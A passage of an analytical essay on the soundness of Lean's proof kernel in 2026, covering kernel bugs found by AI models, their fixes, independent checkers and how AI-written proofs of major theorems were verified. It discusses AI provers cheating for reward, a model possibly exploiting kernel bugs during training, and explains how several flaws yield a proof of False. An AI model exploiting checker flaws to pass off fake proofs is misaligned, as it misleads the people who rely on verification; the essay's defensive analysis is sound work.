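Max and Thomas have a bet about what would happen if the author of a false proof tried to hide the trick. Max wins $256 for charity if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

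Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects models to cheat and people to find more soundness bugs. He is betting that the community will notice quickly.

He argues that a trick that fools the kernel can usually be detected in some other way. If we print the bad declaration from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and read it back in, the elaborator rejects it. Inspecting it interactively in the editor also produces an error. Programmers could automate such tests and run them safely on every declaration in a project by working from the exported proof.

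These tests worked on the Collatz proof, but it was an easy case. It was presented as settling a famous problem, so people were suspicious from the start, and its author was happy for them to find the trick. People would pay much less attention to a false lemma deep inside a large project. Thomas admits that a small exploit in a large package is "a completely different story", given that language models can produce 100 million lines of code.

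### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Two days after the fix, Paulson asked on his blog, Machine Logic, why Lean's kernel contained the faulty code at all. He made separate complaints about stored proofs and the size of kernels.

The first extends the case Paulson made in 2022 for the LCF architecture. He considers stored proofs a waste of memory and compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. He adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

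The 2022 arithmetic bug that de Moura cites seems to be one such case. Rocq has a similar one, the lost universe constraints that Tassi found with coqchk, although coqchk isn't fully independent of the main kernel. Such cases are rare, but until recently few people looked for them.

Paulson's second complaint is harder to answer. He borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In set theory or the simple type theory of HOL Light, a few basic principles are enough to construct inductive types and recursive functions. Lean and Rocq build these types and functions into the kernel, where a mistake can lead to a contradiction.

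For example, we can construct the set of even numbers from two rules: 0 is even, and n + 2 is even whenever n is. We first turn the rules into an operation on sets of numbers, F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}. This operation is monotone, meaning that if X is contained in Y, then F(X) is contained in F(Y). By a general theorem about monotone operations, there is a smallest set E with F(E) = E, and it is the intersection of all sets X for which F(X) is contained in X. This set E contains exactly the even numbers.

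The construction also gives us induction. Suppose 0 has some property and n + 2 has it whenever n does. Then the numbers with the property form one of the sets X in the intersection, so every even number has the property.

In Isabelle, code outside the kernel does constructions like this for much more complicated types, and the kernel checks each step. Recursive functions take more work because the code must first prove that a function satisfying the equations exists. If that code drops an argument, as Lean's kernel did, the construction should fail or produce a useless theorem. But Isabelle's trusted code still has to check definitions, and it accepted Kunčar and Popescu's circular example.

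### Replies to Paulson

Computation explains the need for such large kernels better than stored proofs do, though Paulson suggests that only systems with stored proofs seem to need them. Isabelle can record its proofs too, and this doesn't force it to build inductive types into its logic. The kernels of Lean and Rocq, however, have to compute when they compare types, so they need rules for running recursive functions. A proof that a function exists, like the ones Isabelle constructs, doesn't by itself give the kernel an efficient way to compute the function's values.

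This justifies having some form of recursion in the kernel, but not the translation of nested types into plain types that the kernel can already handle. An earlier proposal in the *Zulip Chat Archive* would have moved that translation out of the kernel. Other code would generate the plain types, and the kernel would only check and carry out the replacement of one definition with another. For example, the natural numbers could become lists of an item that carries no information, so that a list's length is the number. The proposal's author thought the method was sound but had not proved it. With this design, a translation that lost an argument would probably have caused an error instead of a proof of False.

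Breitner has started work on another approach, which Thomas describes in the post about the bet. It leaves Lean's inductive types unchanged, translates each one into simpler types after it is created, and checks the result with a verified kernel for a simpler logic.

De Moura's account of the bug, published two days after Paulson's post, doesn't mention the post but does defend stored proofs. Because a proof term is data, the kernel can check it in a separate process that the prover's code never enters. Mark Adams's five-line proof of False in HOL Light, an LCF system, exploited the lack of this separation.

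De Moura is right about isolation and Paulson about size, and a proof assistant can both have a small logic and store its proofs. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate".

### More kernels and a simpler one

The Lean team has mostly responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean now comes with con-leche and con-ron as well as nanoda and Lean4Lean. With the `--paranoid` option, `lake check` runs all four, plus a version of the official kernel designed to stop when memory is corrupted instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

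Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect it. Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. He then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron should reject a false proof that exploits Lean's runtime, for much the same reason that the reference-count bug did not affect nanoda.

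Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. An AI-written correctness proof could exploit a bug in that kernel, but Breitner's supervision and a published outline of the argument reduce that risk. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would reduce it further.

Paulson's complaint about the burden of stored proofs has become more relevant as AI-written projects have grown. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib's source code in about 100 seconds with eight threads. But Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to projects this large. His team is working on a more compact export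 format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. External checking is still feasible for some very large proofs. In November, nanoda accepted the full Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and con-leche and Lean4Lean accepted it too.

Lean's developers have also begun to simplify the official kernel, which comes closer to what Paulson wants. Arthur Adjedj, who had pointed out a case related to the July bug, is carrying out a plan to renovate the kernel and writing simpler ones. Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and updates its correctness proof each time, so if a change introduced a new hole, he should reach a step he can't prove.

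## What OpenAI's models found in the Lean kernel in summer 2026

Three days before Kumar published his Collatz repository, the Lean team released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more flaws that the company's internal models had found. All four could lead to a proof of False, but Hulin's bug was a risk only to people who run the prover's code alongside the kernel.

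### A leftover variable

The Lean kernel replaces a function's arguments with fresh symbols called free variables. Each one stands for something assumed, so a finished proof that still contains one may rest on an unstated assumption. The kernel rejected leftover free variables in definitions and theorems. It didn't reject them in opaque declarations, whose values it checks but never unfolds.

Hulin's report is issue 14484 on Lean's bug tracker, and the fix came out on 22 July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) page, a malicious metaprogram could use the gap to get any theorem past the kernel, including False. But the Lean team said the bug opened no new route for an attacker. The metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has "blunter" ways to make the system accept a bad proof, such as adding a theorem without the kernel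 checking it. Comparator isn't affected, because it replays only the exported proof.

That argument is convincing for anyone who uses Comparator. It is less convincing for a laboratory that trains a prover by compiling the model's files directly, because the model's code then runs in the same process as the kernel. The bug was one of several loopholes in such a setup, and the fix leaves the others open.

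Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed a whole group of kernel problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) page marks each one by whether it affected users of Comparator. These are the definite soundness bugs:

| What Lean failed to handle | Did it affect Comparator? |
|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | No |
| The types of unused arguments in nested types (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
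| An unspecified problem in the module system | No |
| Universe levels that simplify to the level of propositions | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | No |

The Lean Language Reference also recommends using an external checker such as nanoda for the two bugs that affected Comparator. Lean 4.33.0 also made the kernel compare the type names in projections, a precaution in the same area as the bug Kumar exploited in nanoda.

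Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed Selsam's three flaws. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) page, for the September release, says ordinary source code doesn't trigger any of the flaws. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

The same page attributes the three flaws to adversarial testing with AI, which suggests that OpenAI was looking for them. Max, who has a bet about false Lean proofs, wrote in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that OpenAI might instead have noticed some of its bugs when a model in training exploited them for reward. If so, the training may also have taught that model to look for more.

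### Grouping terms that the kernel had found equal

The kernel stores the results of comparisons to avoid repeating work. Before the fix, it did this by grouping terms in a data structure called union-find. Whenever the equality test found two terms equal, the kernel merged their groups. It then treated any two terms in the same group as equal without running the test.

This shortcut gives the same results as the test only if the test is transitive, meaning that whenever v0 tests equal to v1 and v1 tests equal to v2, v0 also tests equal to v2. Lean's test isn't transitive. Vaishnav (2025) illustrates this with a proposition K whose only constructor is mk. In the example, k is an arbitrary proof of K, and f is a function on proofs of K with f(mk) = true. The three values are v0 = f(k), v1 = f(mk) and v2 = true.

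- v0 equals v1, because Lean counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and f gives equal results on equal inputs.
- v1 equals v2, because f(mk) computes to true.
- A direct comparison of v0 and v2 may fail. The symbol k isn't literally mk, so f(k) doesn't compute any further, and the test doesn't search for a useful term in between.

Lean has a special rule that replaces k with mk here, so in practice this comparison succeeds. But other cases remain, and Vaishnav explains that Lean's type checker "does not (and cannot)" implement transitivity in general.

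For three terms without such a rule, the kernel's answer depended on what it had compared before:

| Successful comparisons so far | Groups | Are v0 and v2 equal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | {v0}, {v1}, {v2} | No, because the test fails |
| v0 and v1 | {v0, v1}, {v2} | No, because the test fails |
| v0 and v1, then v1 and v2 | {v0, v1, v2} | Yes, without running the test |

"Yes" is the correct answer. The test never wrongly reports that two terms are equal, and equality in Lean's logic is transitive, so v0 and v2 are equal. But other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time. A carefully constructed type declaration could exploit the change while the kernel generated the type's recursor, the rule for induction and recursion on that type.

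In the exploit, a mismatch between a recursor's type and its computation rule led to a proof of False. The recursor for the natural numbers shows how such a mismatch can cause trouble. To define a function R by recursion, we supply the value R(0) and a step function that takes n and R(n) and returns R(n + 1). The computation rule is therefore R(n + 1) = step(n, R(n)). Suppose the recursor's type requires step to take both arguments, but the computation rule supplies only n. Then R(n + 1) computes to step(n), which is a function that still needs an argument. The kernel would treat this function as a finished result of a different type.

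The developers replaced the groups with a list of the pairs the kernel has compared successfully. The kernel may now miss some equalities it used to find through the groups. That can make it reject a valid proof, but whether it finds two terms equal no longer depends on earlier comparisons.

Lean users had known for years that the test wasn't transitive. In February 2023 Eric Wieser mentioned it to another user in the *Zulip Chat Archive* and added, "It turns out we hardly ever care." This was reasonable when people wrote the proofs. After Selsam's report, an OpenAI agent used the flaw to build two distinct exploits.

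A proof that the equality test is correct might not have revealed the problem. Carneiro's specification for Lean4Lean lets the test return "equal" whenever the rules of the logic make two terms equal, and the groups met that requirement. The mistake would have shown up later, in a proof that the generated recursors are correct, which is one of the parts Lean4Lean still lacks.

### "No" when the kernel couldn't tell

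Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must stop people from extracting data stored in a proof. Suppose one proof contained true and another proof of the same proposition contained false. Because the proofs are equal, the values extracted from them would also be equal, which gives true = false. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "tutorial/081_projProp2"*, the kernel prevents this because it "disallows data projections out of propositional structures".

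To apply the rule, the kernel must determine whether a structure is a proposition. It works out the structure's type, evaluates that type as far as it can, and compares the result with Prop, the type of propositions. Sometimes the evaluation gets stuck because it depends on something the kernel can't evaluate. The stuck expression isn't literally Prop, so under the old test the kernel treated the structure as ordinary data and allowed the projection.

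The kernel had not checked whether the computation ended in a universe. Prop is a universe, and so are the types that contain ordinary data types, but a stuck expression is not. The kernel now rejects the term if the computation does not end in a universe.

A mistaken "no" from the equality test usually makes the kernel stricter, but a mistaken "no" from the proposition test removes a restriction. The 20-bit field that Carneiro investigated had a similar fault, because the default value turned on shortcuts when the true value didn't fit. Kernel programmers therefore have to work out which answer is the cautious one for each test.

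The first repair also missed a copy of the old check in the code for inductive types, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) page. According to a comment in the file, this code should have used the shared check. The developers repaired the copy separately and added a test based on another exploit from Selsam, which OpenAI's internal models had generated.

The equality cache and the proposition test could fail together. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a proof of False in which the cache leads the kernel to classify the same structure in two ways. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* describes a related proof that doesn't need the cache, so repairing only the cache would have left the kernel unsound.

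Lean checkers still differ on whether they allow projections from a structure that can be a proposition at one universe level and ordinary data at another. The official kernel allows them in Lean Kernel Arena's examples, while nanoda and Lean4Lean reject them. The Arena's *Test "corner-cases/proj-maybe-prop-past"* accepts either result. Nobody has shown that this difference leads to a proof of False, but it means that two careful programmers can read Lean's rules differently.

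### A counter that could overflow

Selsam's third flaw was in Lean's runtime, which did not check whether a 32-bit reference count could still go up by one. The count could therefore overflow and make the runtime free memory still in use.

A signed 32-bit number can reach about 2.1 billion. At eight bytes each, that many references take up about 17 gigabytes, which probably explains why the attack needs at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

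The developers adopted a method from Koka, another programming language. When a count overflows, the runtime freezes the object and never frees it. A program may then keep some memory it no longer needs, but it can't reuse memory that something else still refers to.

### Which checkers caught the flaws

The table shows how the official kernel and other checkers responded to Selsam's three flaws. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the result.

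| Flaw | Official kernel before the fix | Nanoda | Lean4Lean | lean-inductive-models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality cache (two exploits) | Accepted both | Caught both | No result reported | Caught both |
| Proposition test | Accepted the false proof | Accepted the false proof | Developers believe it lacks the bug | No result reported |
| Reference counter | Vulnerable with at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Uses Lean's runtime | Written in Lean |

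Nanoda is a good defence against two of the three flaws, but the false proof that exploited the proposition test passed both it and the official kernel. In the Collatz case, Kumar needed two unrelated bugs that happened to fit together, but here a single mistake shared by both programs was enough. We therefore can't estimate the chance of fooling both checkers by multiplying the chances of fooling each one.

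Separate programmers can make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete description. Thomas, who took the other side of Max's bet, complains that Lean has no written type theory that exactly matches its kernel, so the theory is in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". Someone writing another checker may have to consult the official kernel about unusual cases, and can then copy its errors. Even without looking at the official code, a programmer could easily write "is this a proposition?" as a function with only two answers. Either explanation could apply to nanoda, and the release notes don't settle which.

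For mistakes about the rules, a second checker that works by a different method seems more promising than one written in another language, which doesn't help. lean-inductive-models has to justify recursors through simpler types, rather than just generate them again as the official kernel does, so a recursor with a missing argument is likely to cause a failure.

### Hardening the kernel

The Lean team also added checks that should limit the damage from undiscovered bugs. The most important check covers recursors, which the kernel used to generate and then install without checking them again. The kernel now checks each recursor's type and confirms that each computation rule produces a result of the type the recursor is declared to return.

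In the example of the natural numbers, the faulty result step(n) is a function, so it has a type. A check that only tested whether the rule was well typed would accept it. The new check compares the type of step(n) with the expected type of R(n + 1) and finds the mismatch, so it would have rejected a recursor of this kind even if the equality cache had remained faulty. The check doesn't affect which well-formed declarations the kernel accepts.

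The developers also limited the size of natural numbers in the kernel to 128 megabytes by default, enough for roughly 300 million decimal digits. Without a limit, a short proof can demand an enormous calculation. The number 2^(2^40), for instance, takes about 137 gigabytes to store in binary. The limit saves time and memory, and keeps the kernel's calculations within a range where people have used the arithmetic library extensively. Users can raise the limit with the setting `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE`.

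That library is GMP, and the bugs that can give Lean unsound results are in versions before 6.3.0. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2, which came from an old collection of packages chosen so that Lean would run on many systems. An independent checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error.

Official releases now use GMP 6.3.0. Anyone who builds Lean with an older version of GMP gets an error before compilation starts, and can either switch to Lean's own arithmetic code or override the error. Overriding it is unsafe for checking untrusted proofs, because the kernel would again depend on the old library.

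Lean 4.33.0 had already made the kernel more predictable in another way. The depth of nesting at which the kernel stops checking a term used to depend on the computer, the build and the compiler's optimisation settings, but now depends on one option, `maxRecDepth`. Two recipients who use the same version and settings should therefore no longer get different results just because one computer has a larger stack, the memory that holds nested function calls.

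### Checkers and verification from September to December

By late November the official kernel had reached version 4.35.0. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that it rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the collection and accepts all 150 valid ones. Nanoda now rejects all 97 as well. The invalid proofs include the tests for the equality cache and the proposition test, and no checker on the site accepts any of those tests.

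Of the 36 checkers that Lean Kernel Arena listed at that point, nine accepted at least one of the invalid proofs. One experimental checker, metalean-fast, still accepted the test with an unused parameter in a nested type, the kind of declaration behind the Collatz "disproof". A checker may lack a fix even when the test for it is public, so a recipient should look at the checker's results before relying on it.

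The 36 programs also amount to fewer than 36 independent checks. Several are versions of one another, such as con-ron and con-ron-stream, or kefir and a second build of kefir for web browsers. There are checkers in Haskell, C#, Java, COBOL, Fortran, x86-64 assembly and TeX, a language for typesetting documents. The TeX checker gives up on most of the large tests, so it adds little protection.

Some of the newer programs are more useful. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch in Rust. An exported proof includes some information about how its inductive types compute. Kiota works this out again instead of trusting the file, which removes one way for a prover to mislead the checker. Kiota accepted no invalid proofs, but it declined two of them and three valid ones.

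Checkers have also become faster. A Rust checker called nano-lean finishes the Mathlib test in 63 seconds of processor time on the Arena's standardised measure, about 32 times as fast as the official kernel. It also gave the right answer on every test with an expected result. A recipient can therefore add nano-lean as another checker with little extra processor time, though these results don't show how independent its design is.

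Breitner's translation of inductive types began as an experiment and is now a program that can check Mathlib. The Arena lists it as ind-models, with correct results on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. It takes 36 minutes on Mathlib, slightly longer than the official kernel.

Verification has advanced mainly through con-leche. Its correctness proof covers inductive types, which the unfinished proof for Lean4Lean does not. In the Arena, con-leche declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones.

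## How AI proofs of major results have been checked

While the Lean team was repairing its kernel, AI companies were publishing proofs of famous open problems, and a Lean file was becoming their usual evidence. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, describes how quickly the practice changed at OpenAI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

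On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, totalling 249 pages, this time with a Lean proof of each. For every main result, the repository lists the formal version, its file and the axioms it uses. According to noze, the results use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the main files contain no placeholders and no `native_decide`. OpenAI also supplied challenge files for Comparator, the Lean team's judging program.

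Comparator assumes that the recipient has written the challenge, or at least read it. Here OpenAI wrote both the challenges and the solutions, so a pass shows that each proof matches OpenAI's formal statement. Someone still has to compare that statement with the conjecture in the paper. The repository lists twelve main results, so comparing the statements is far less work than reading 249 pages. However, the repository's review status at release was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only AI agents had compared them. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

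At least one of the ten results also has support from outside OpenAI. The model had refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebras built from infinite groups, and Shuoxing Zhou independently found a counterexample, partly with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A single valid counterexample refutes the conjecture, so it could be true only if both arguments are wrong.

### OpenAI's October catalogue

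On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company announced that it had formalized "many" of the proofs and would add more formalizations as it obtained them. The figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) and Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena.

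| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at release | 722 | Xena |
| Manuscripts on 9 October | 719 | Kang and Kim |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372 | Leech and colleagues |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 45% | Xena |
| Results whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem | about 38 of 290 | Xena |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | Leech and colleagues |
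| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | Leech and colleagues |

A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean never checked its main theorem. Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the catalogue before all the formalizations were finished.

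The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A kernel reliably catches sign errors in a formal proof, so we would hope to see this, but three papers are too few to show much. Even if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, there would be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked code, and a higher chance if they share a single mistake.

The catalogue lists its own review status as "unchecked", according to Kang and Kim. This seems to mean that nobody had vouched for the match between the formal statements and the papers, since Lean had checked the formal proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed this match. By 12 November, nobody had tested it systematically, although Buzzard had no reason to think that any of the tests would fail.

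OpenAI was more cautious about the papers without Lean code. It warned that some of these results "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the catalogue.

Few people could judge the arguments by reading them. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of the proofs establishes the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for two basic properties of a central construction, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through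 the paper.

The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz's difficulties don't cast doubt on the theorem. They do mean that in early October the certificate was nearly all the evidence for the theorem. But people mostly wanted the conjecture for its consequences, and the paper also proves the main ones without using the conjecture.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that this took 11 days. Nobody will read the whole formalization, because reading its 13 million lines at one per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

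The model formalized a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof himself, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the formalization follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Mathematicians accepted that argument three decades ago. If the 13 million lines exploited a kernel bug, Anthropic would no longer have a formal proof, but the theorem would be as secure as before. The proofs in the October catalogue did not follow arguments that mathematicians had already accepted.

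Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. When he tried to compile it, his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

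That build is stronger evidence than Anthropic's word because someone outside the company ran it. But he ran it on Anthropic's machine, so the company could in principle have controlled what the machine reported. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did this. If we had real reason to distrust a prover or a supplier, we would want the build run on somebody else's hardware, and then the exported proof checked with an independent checker.

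The version of Lean also matters. Lean 4.33.1, which repaired the last of the summer's known kernel flaws, came out two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The project could have used it, but the dates don't show whether it did, because a Lean project stays on its chosen version until its authors change it. Anyone who rebuilds the proof should check the version first.

### Statements that are also too long to read

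The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it without reading the proof. It is still easy to get wrong. On Xena, Buzzard gives a plausible one-line version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel would never accept a proof of that false version, but it could accept a proof of a badly worded statement that happens to be true.

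Other theorems need long chains of definitions before anyone can state them. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of these lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

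He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the library defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. This argument works for definitions that are too narrow. If a definition is so broad that it fits groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem becomes easier to prove, and a successful proof doesn't reveal the mistake. A model that writes both the definitions and the proof has an incentive to make this mistake, so people should check these definitions first.

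In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn against doing it as fast as possible. They expect a rushed effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Definitions that nobody has read could cause such damage, because later theorems depend on them.

### Results with a second proof

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the basic problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation. One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, so it can't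 have copied the idea from OpenAI's release.

A specialist who writes a simpler proof on paper doesn't use Lean's kernel, its compiler or OpenAI's formal definitions, so a bug in any of these can't affect the new proof. The specialist also states the theorem in familiar terms, and would probably notice if the formal version were weaker. If the Lean file had passed only by exploiting a kernel bug, someone trying to simplify the argument should have got stuck at the step that depended on the bug.

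People who simplify a proof can copy a subtle mistake from it or add a new one, while Lean is best at checking every inference. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been both simplified by people and checked in Lean, and a single fault is unlikely to undermine both kinds of evidence.

The October catalogue also included a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. The previous record was about n^2.37, and Aaronson notes that the new method takes a completely different approach. Outside researchers have since re-proved the result, according to Andreas Maier's November article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Also in November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can beat the exponent 9/4, with the exponent formalized in Lean. The outside re-proof doesn't cover this lower bound, which needs an entirely different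 argument.

Sometimes the second proof comes from another company's model. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The claim is that no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size is polynomial in n can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries of an n-by-n matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on the size of such a circuit:

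- Anthropic: exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n))
- OpenAI: exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n))

Here Ω means "at least a constant times". A polynomial bound n^k equals exp(k log n), and both log^(4/3) n and log^(5/4) n eventually exceed k log n for any fixed k, so either bound proves the conjecture. Anthropic's bound is stronger and implies OpenAI's, so if OpenAI's proof had a mistake, Anthropic's would still establish the conjecture and both bounds. If Anthropic's proof had a mistake, OpenAI's would still prove the conjecture, but the stronger bound would be unproved.

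The October catalogue included Lean code for a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Kang and Kim mention that this was one of two results that OpenAI hadn't produced by its standard procedure. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. That theorem puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2, so it implies OpenAI's partial result.

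The two proofs about the zeta function have different authors, but both rely on Lean. A flaw in Lean could in principle affect both, but it wouldn't affect a re-proof on paper. Checking a proof with several checkers, as people have done with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reduces this risk.

### Rechecking old proofs after a kernel fix

There are no known reports of anyone rechecking an existing library or AI proof because of a kernel fix, though it may have happened without being reported. When maintainers move a Lean project to a new version of Lean, they have to rebuild it, and the new kernel rechecks every proof.

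A repaired kernel, version 4.35.0, has accepted the copy of Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena. This was a routine test of the checker and covers only that copy. Enrico Tassi's recheck of a Rocq library came before the fix and revealed the bug, so it doesn't show that the library passes a repaired kernel.

OpenAI's ten August proofs are the obvious candidates for a recheck. The company published them on 1 August, and Lean's developers fixed the three flaws that OpenAI's own models had found only on 21 August, so any official kernel that checked the proofs before their release had those flaws. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit them, and a recipient could find out by running exported copies through a current kernel and several other checkers. These flaws give no reason to recheck the October catalogue, which OpenAI built with a version of Lean released after the fixes, according to Kang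 and Kim.

No finite number of successful checks can show that a kernel is sound, so a recheck can rule out only the flaws that people have already repaired.

A proof that fails a recheck could still be valid, because the summer's changes can also make the kernel reject valid proofs. To check, someone would have to find the declaration that failed and try to prove it another way.

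## How much an accepted proof should raise confidence

A recipient whose proof has passed every available checker still can't be certain that it is valid, but can estimate how likely that is. The model used here is the author's own, and it needs two numbers:

- g is the chance that the prover's search finds a genuine proof of the statement.
- e is the chance that, if the search doesn't find a genuine proof, it finds something that the checker wrongly accepts.

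The search ends in a genuine proof with probability g and in an accepted fake with probability (1 − g)e. Otherwise the recipient gets nothing. The probability that an accepted object is genuine is therefore

g / (g + (1 − g)e)

| g | e | Chance that an accepted proof is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 50% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of a genuine proof by 1/e. With g = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a checker with e = 0.001 raises them to about 111 to 1. With g = 0.001, they start at 1 to 999, so the same checker only makes them about even. A proof of a statement that seemed far beyond the prover's reach therefore needs a much better checker than a proof of a routine lemma. This is one reason to be suspicious of an unexpected disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

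Better AI raises both g and e. Models have now settled many famous problems, so g is higher than it used to be for a hard conjecture, which makes an accepted proof more credible. But the same models are better at finding kernel bugs, which raises e. Anyone who keeps a proof can also lower e later by rechecking it, which the operators of a one-bit oracle cannot do.

A statement can be true even if its accepted proof is a fake. Suppose we gave the statement a 50 percent chance of being true before seeing the proof, and that fakes are equally easy to find for true and false statements. If g and e are both 0.1, an accepted proof has a 53 percent chance of being genuine, but the statement has a 74 percent chance of being true. If e were 1, acceptance would leave the statement's chance of being true at 50 percent.

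Inferring that a theorem is true from a genuine proof also requires some trust in the logic. Kang and Kim show that for many theorems this trust can be quite limited. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some whole numbers would violate it, and Lean could confirm this by arithmetic. Given a genuine proof of the theorem, Lean's logic would then prove both the theorem and its negation. The theorem can therefore have a genuine proof and still be false only if the logic is inconsistent. The same argument works for any statement that a single finite calculation would refute if it were false.

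### What repeated search does to e

The number e describes a whole search, not a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a fake by accident, the chance of at least one fake in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that g stays at 0.1, as it would if more attempts didn't help the prover find a genuine proof.

| Attempts | e | Chance that an accepted proof is genuine |
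|---|---|---|
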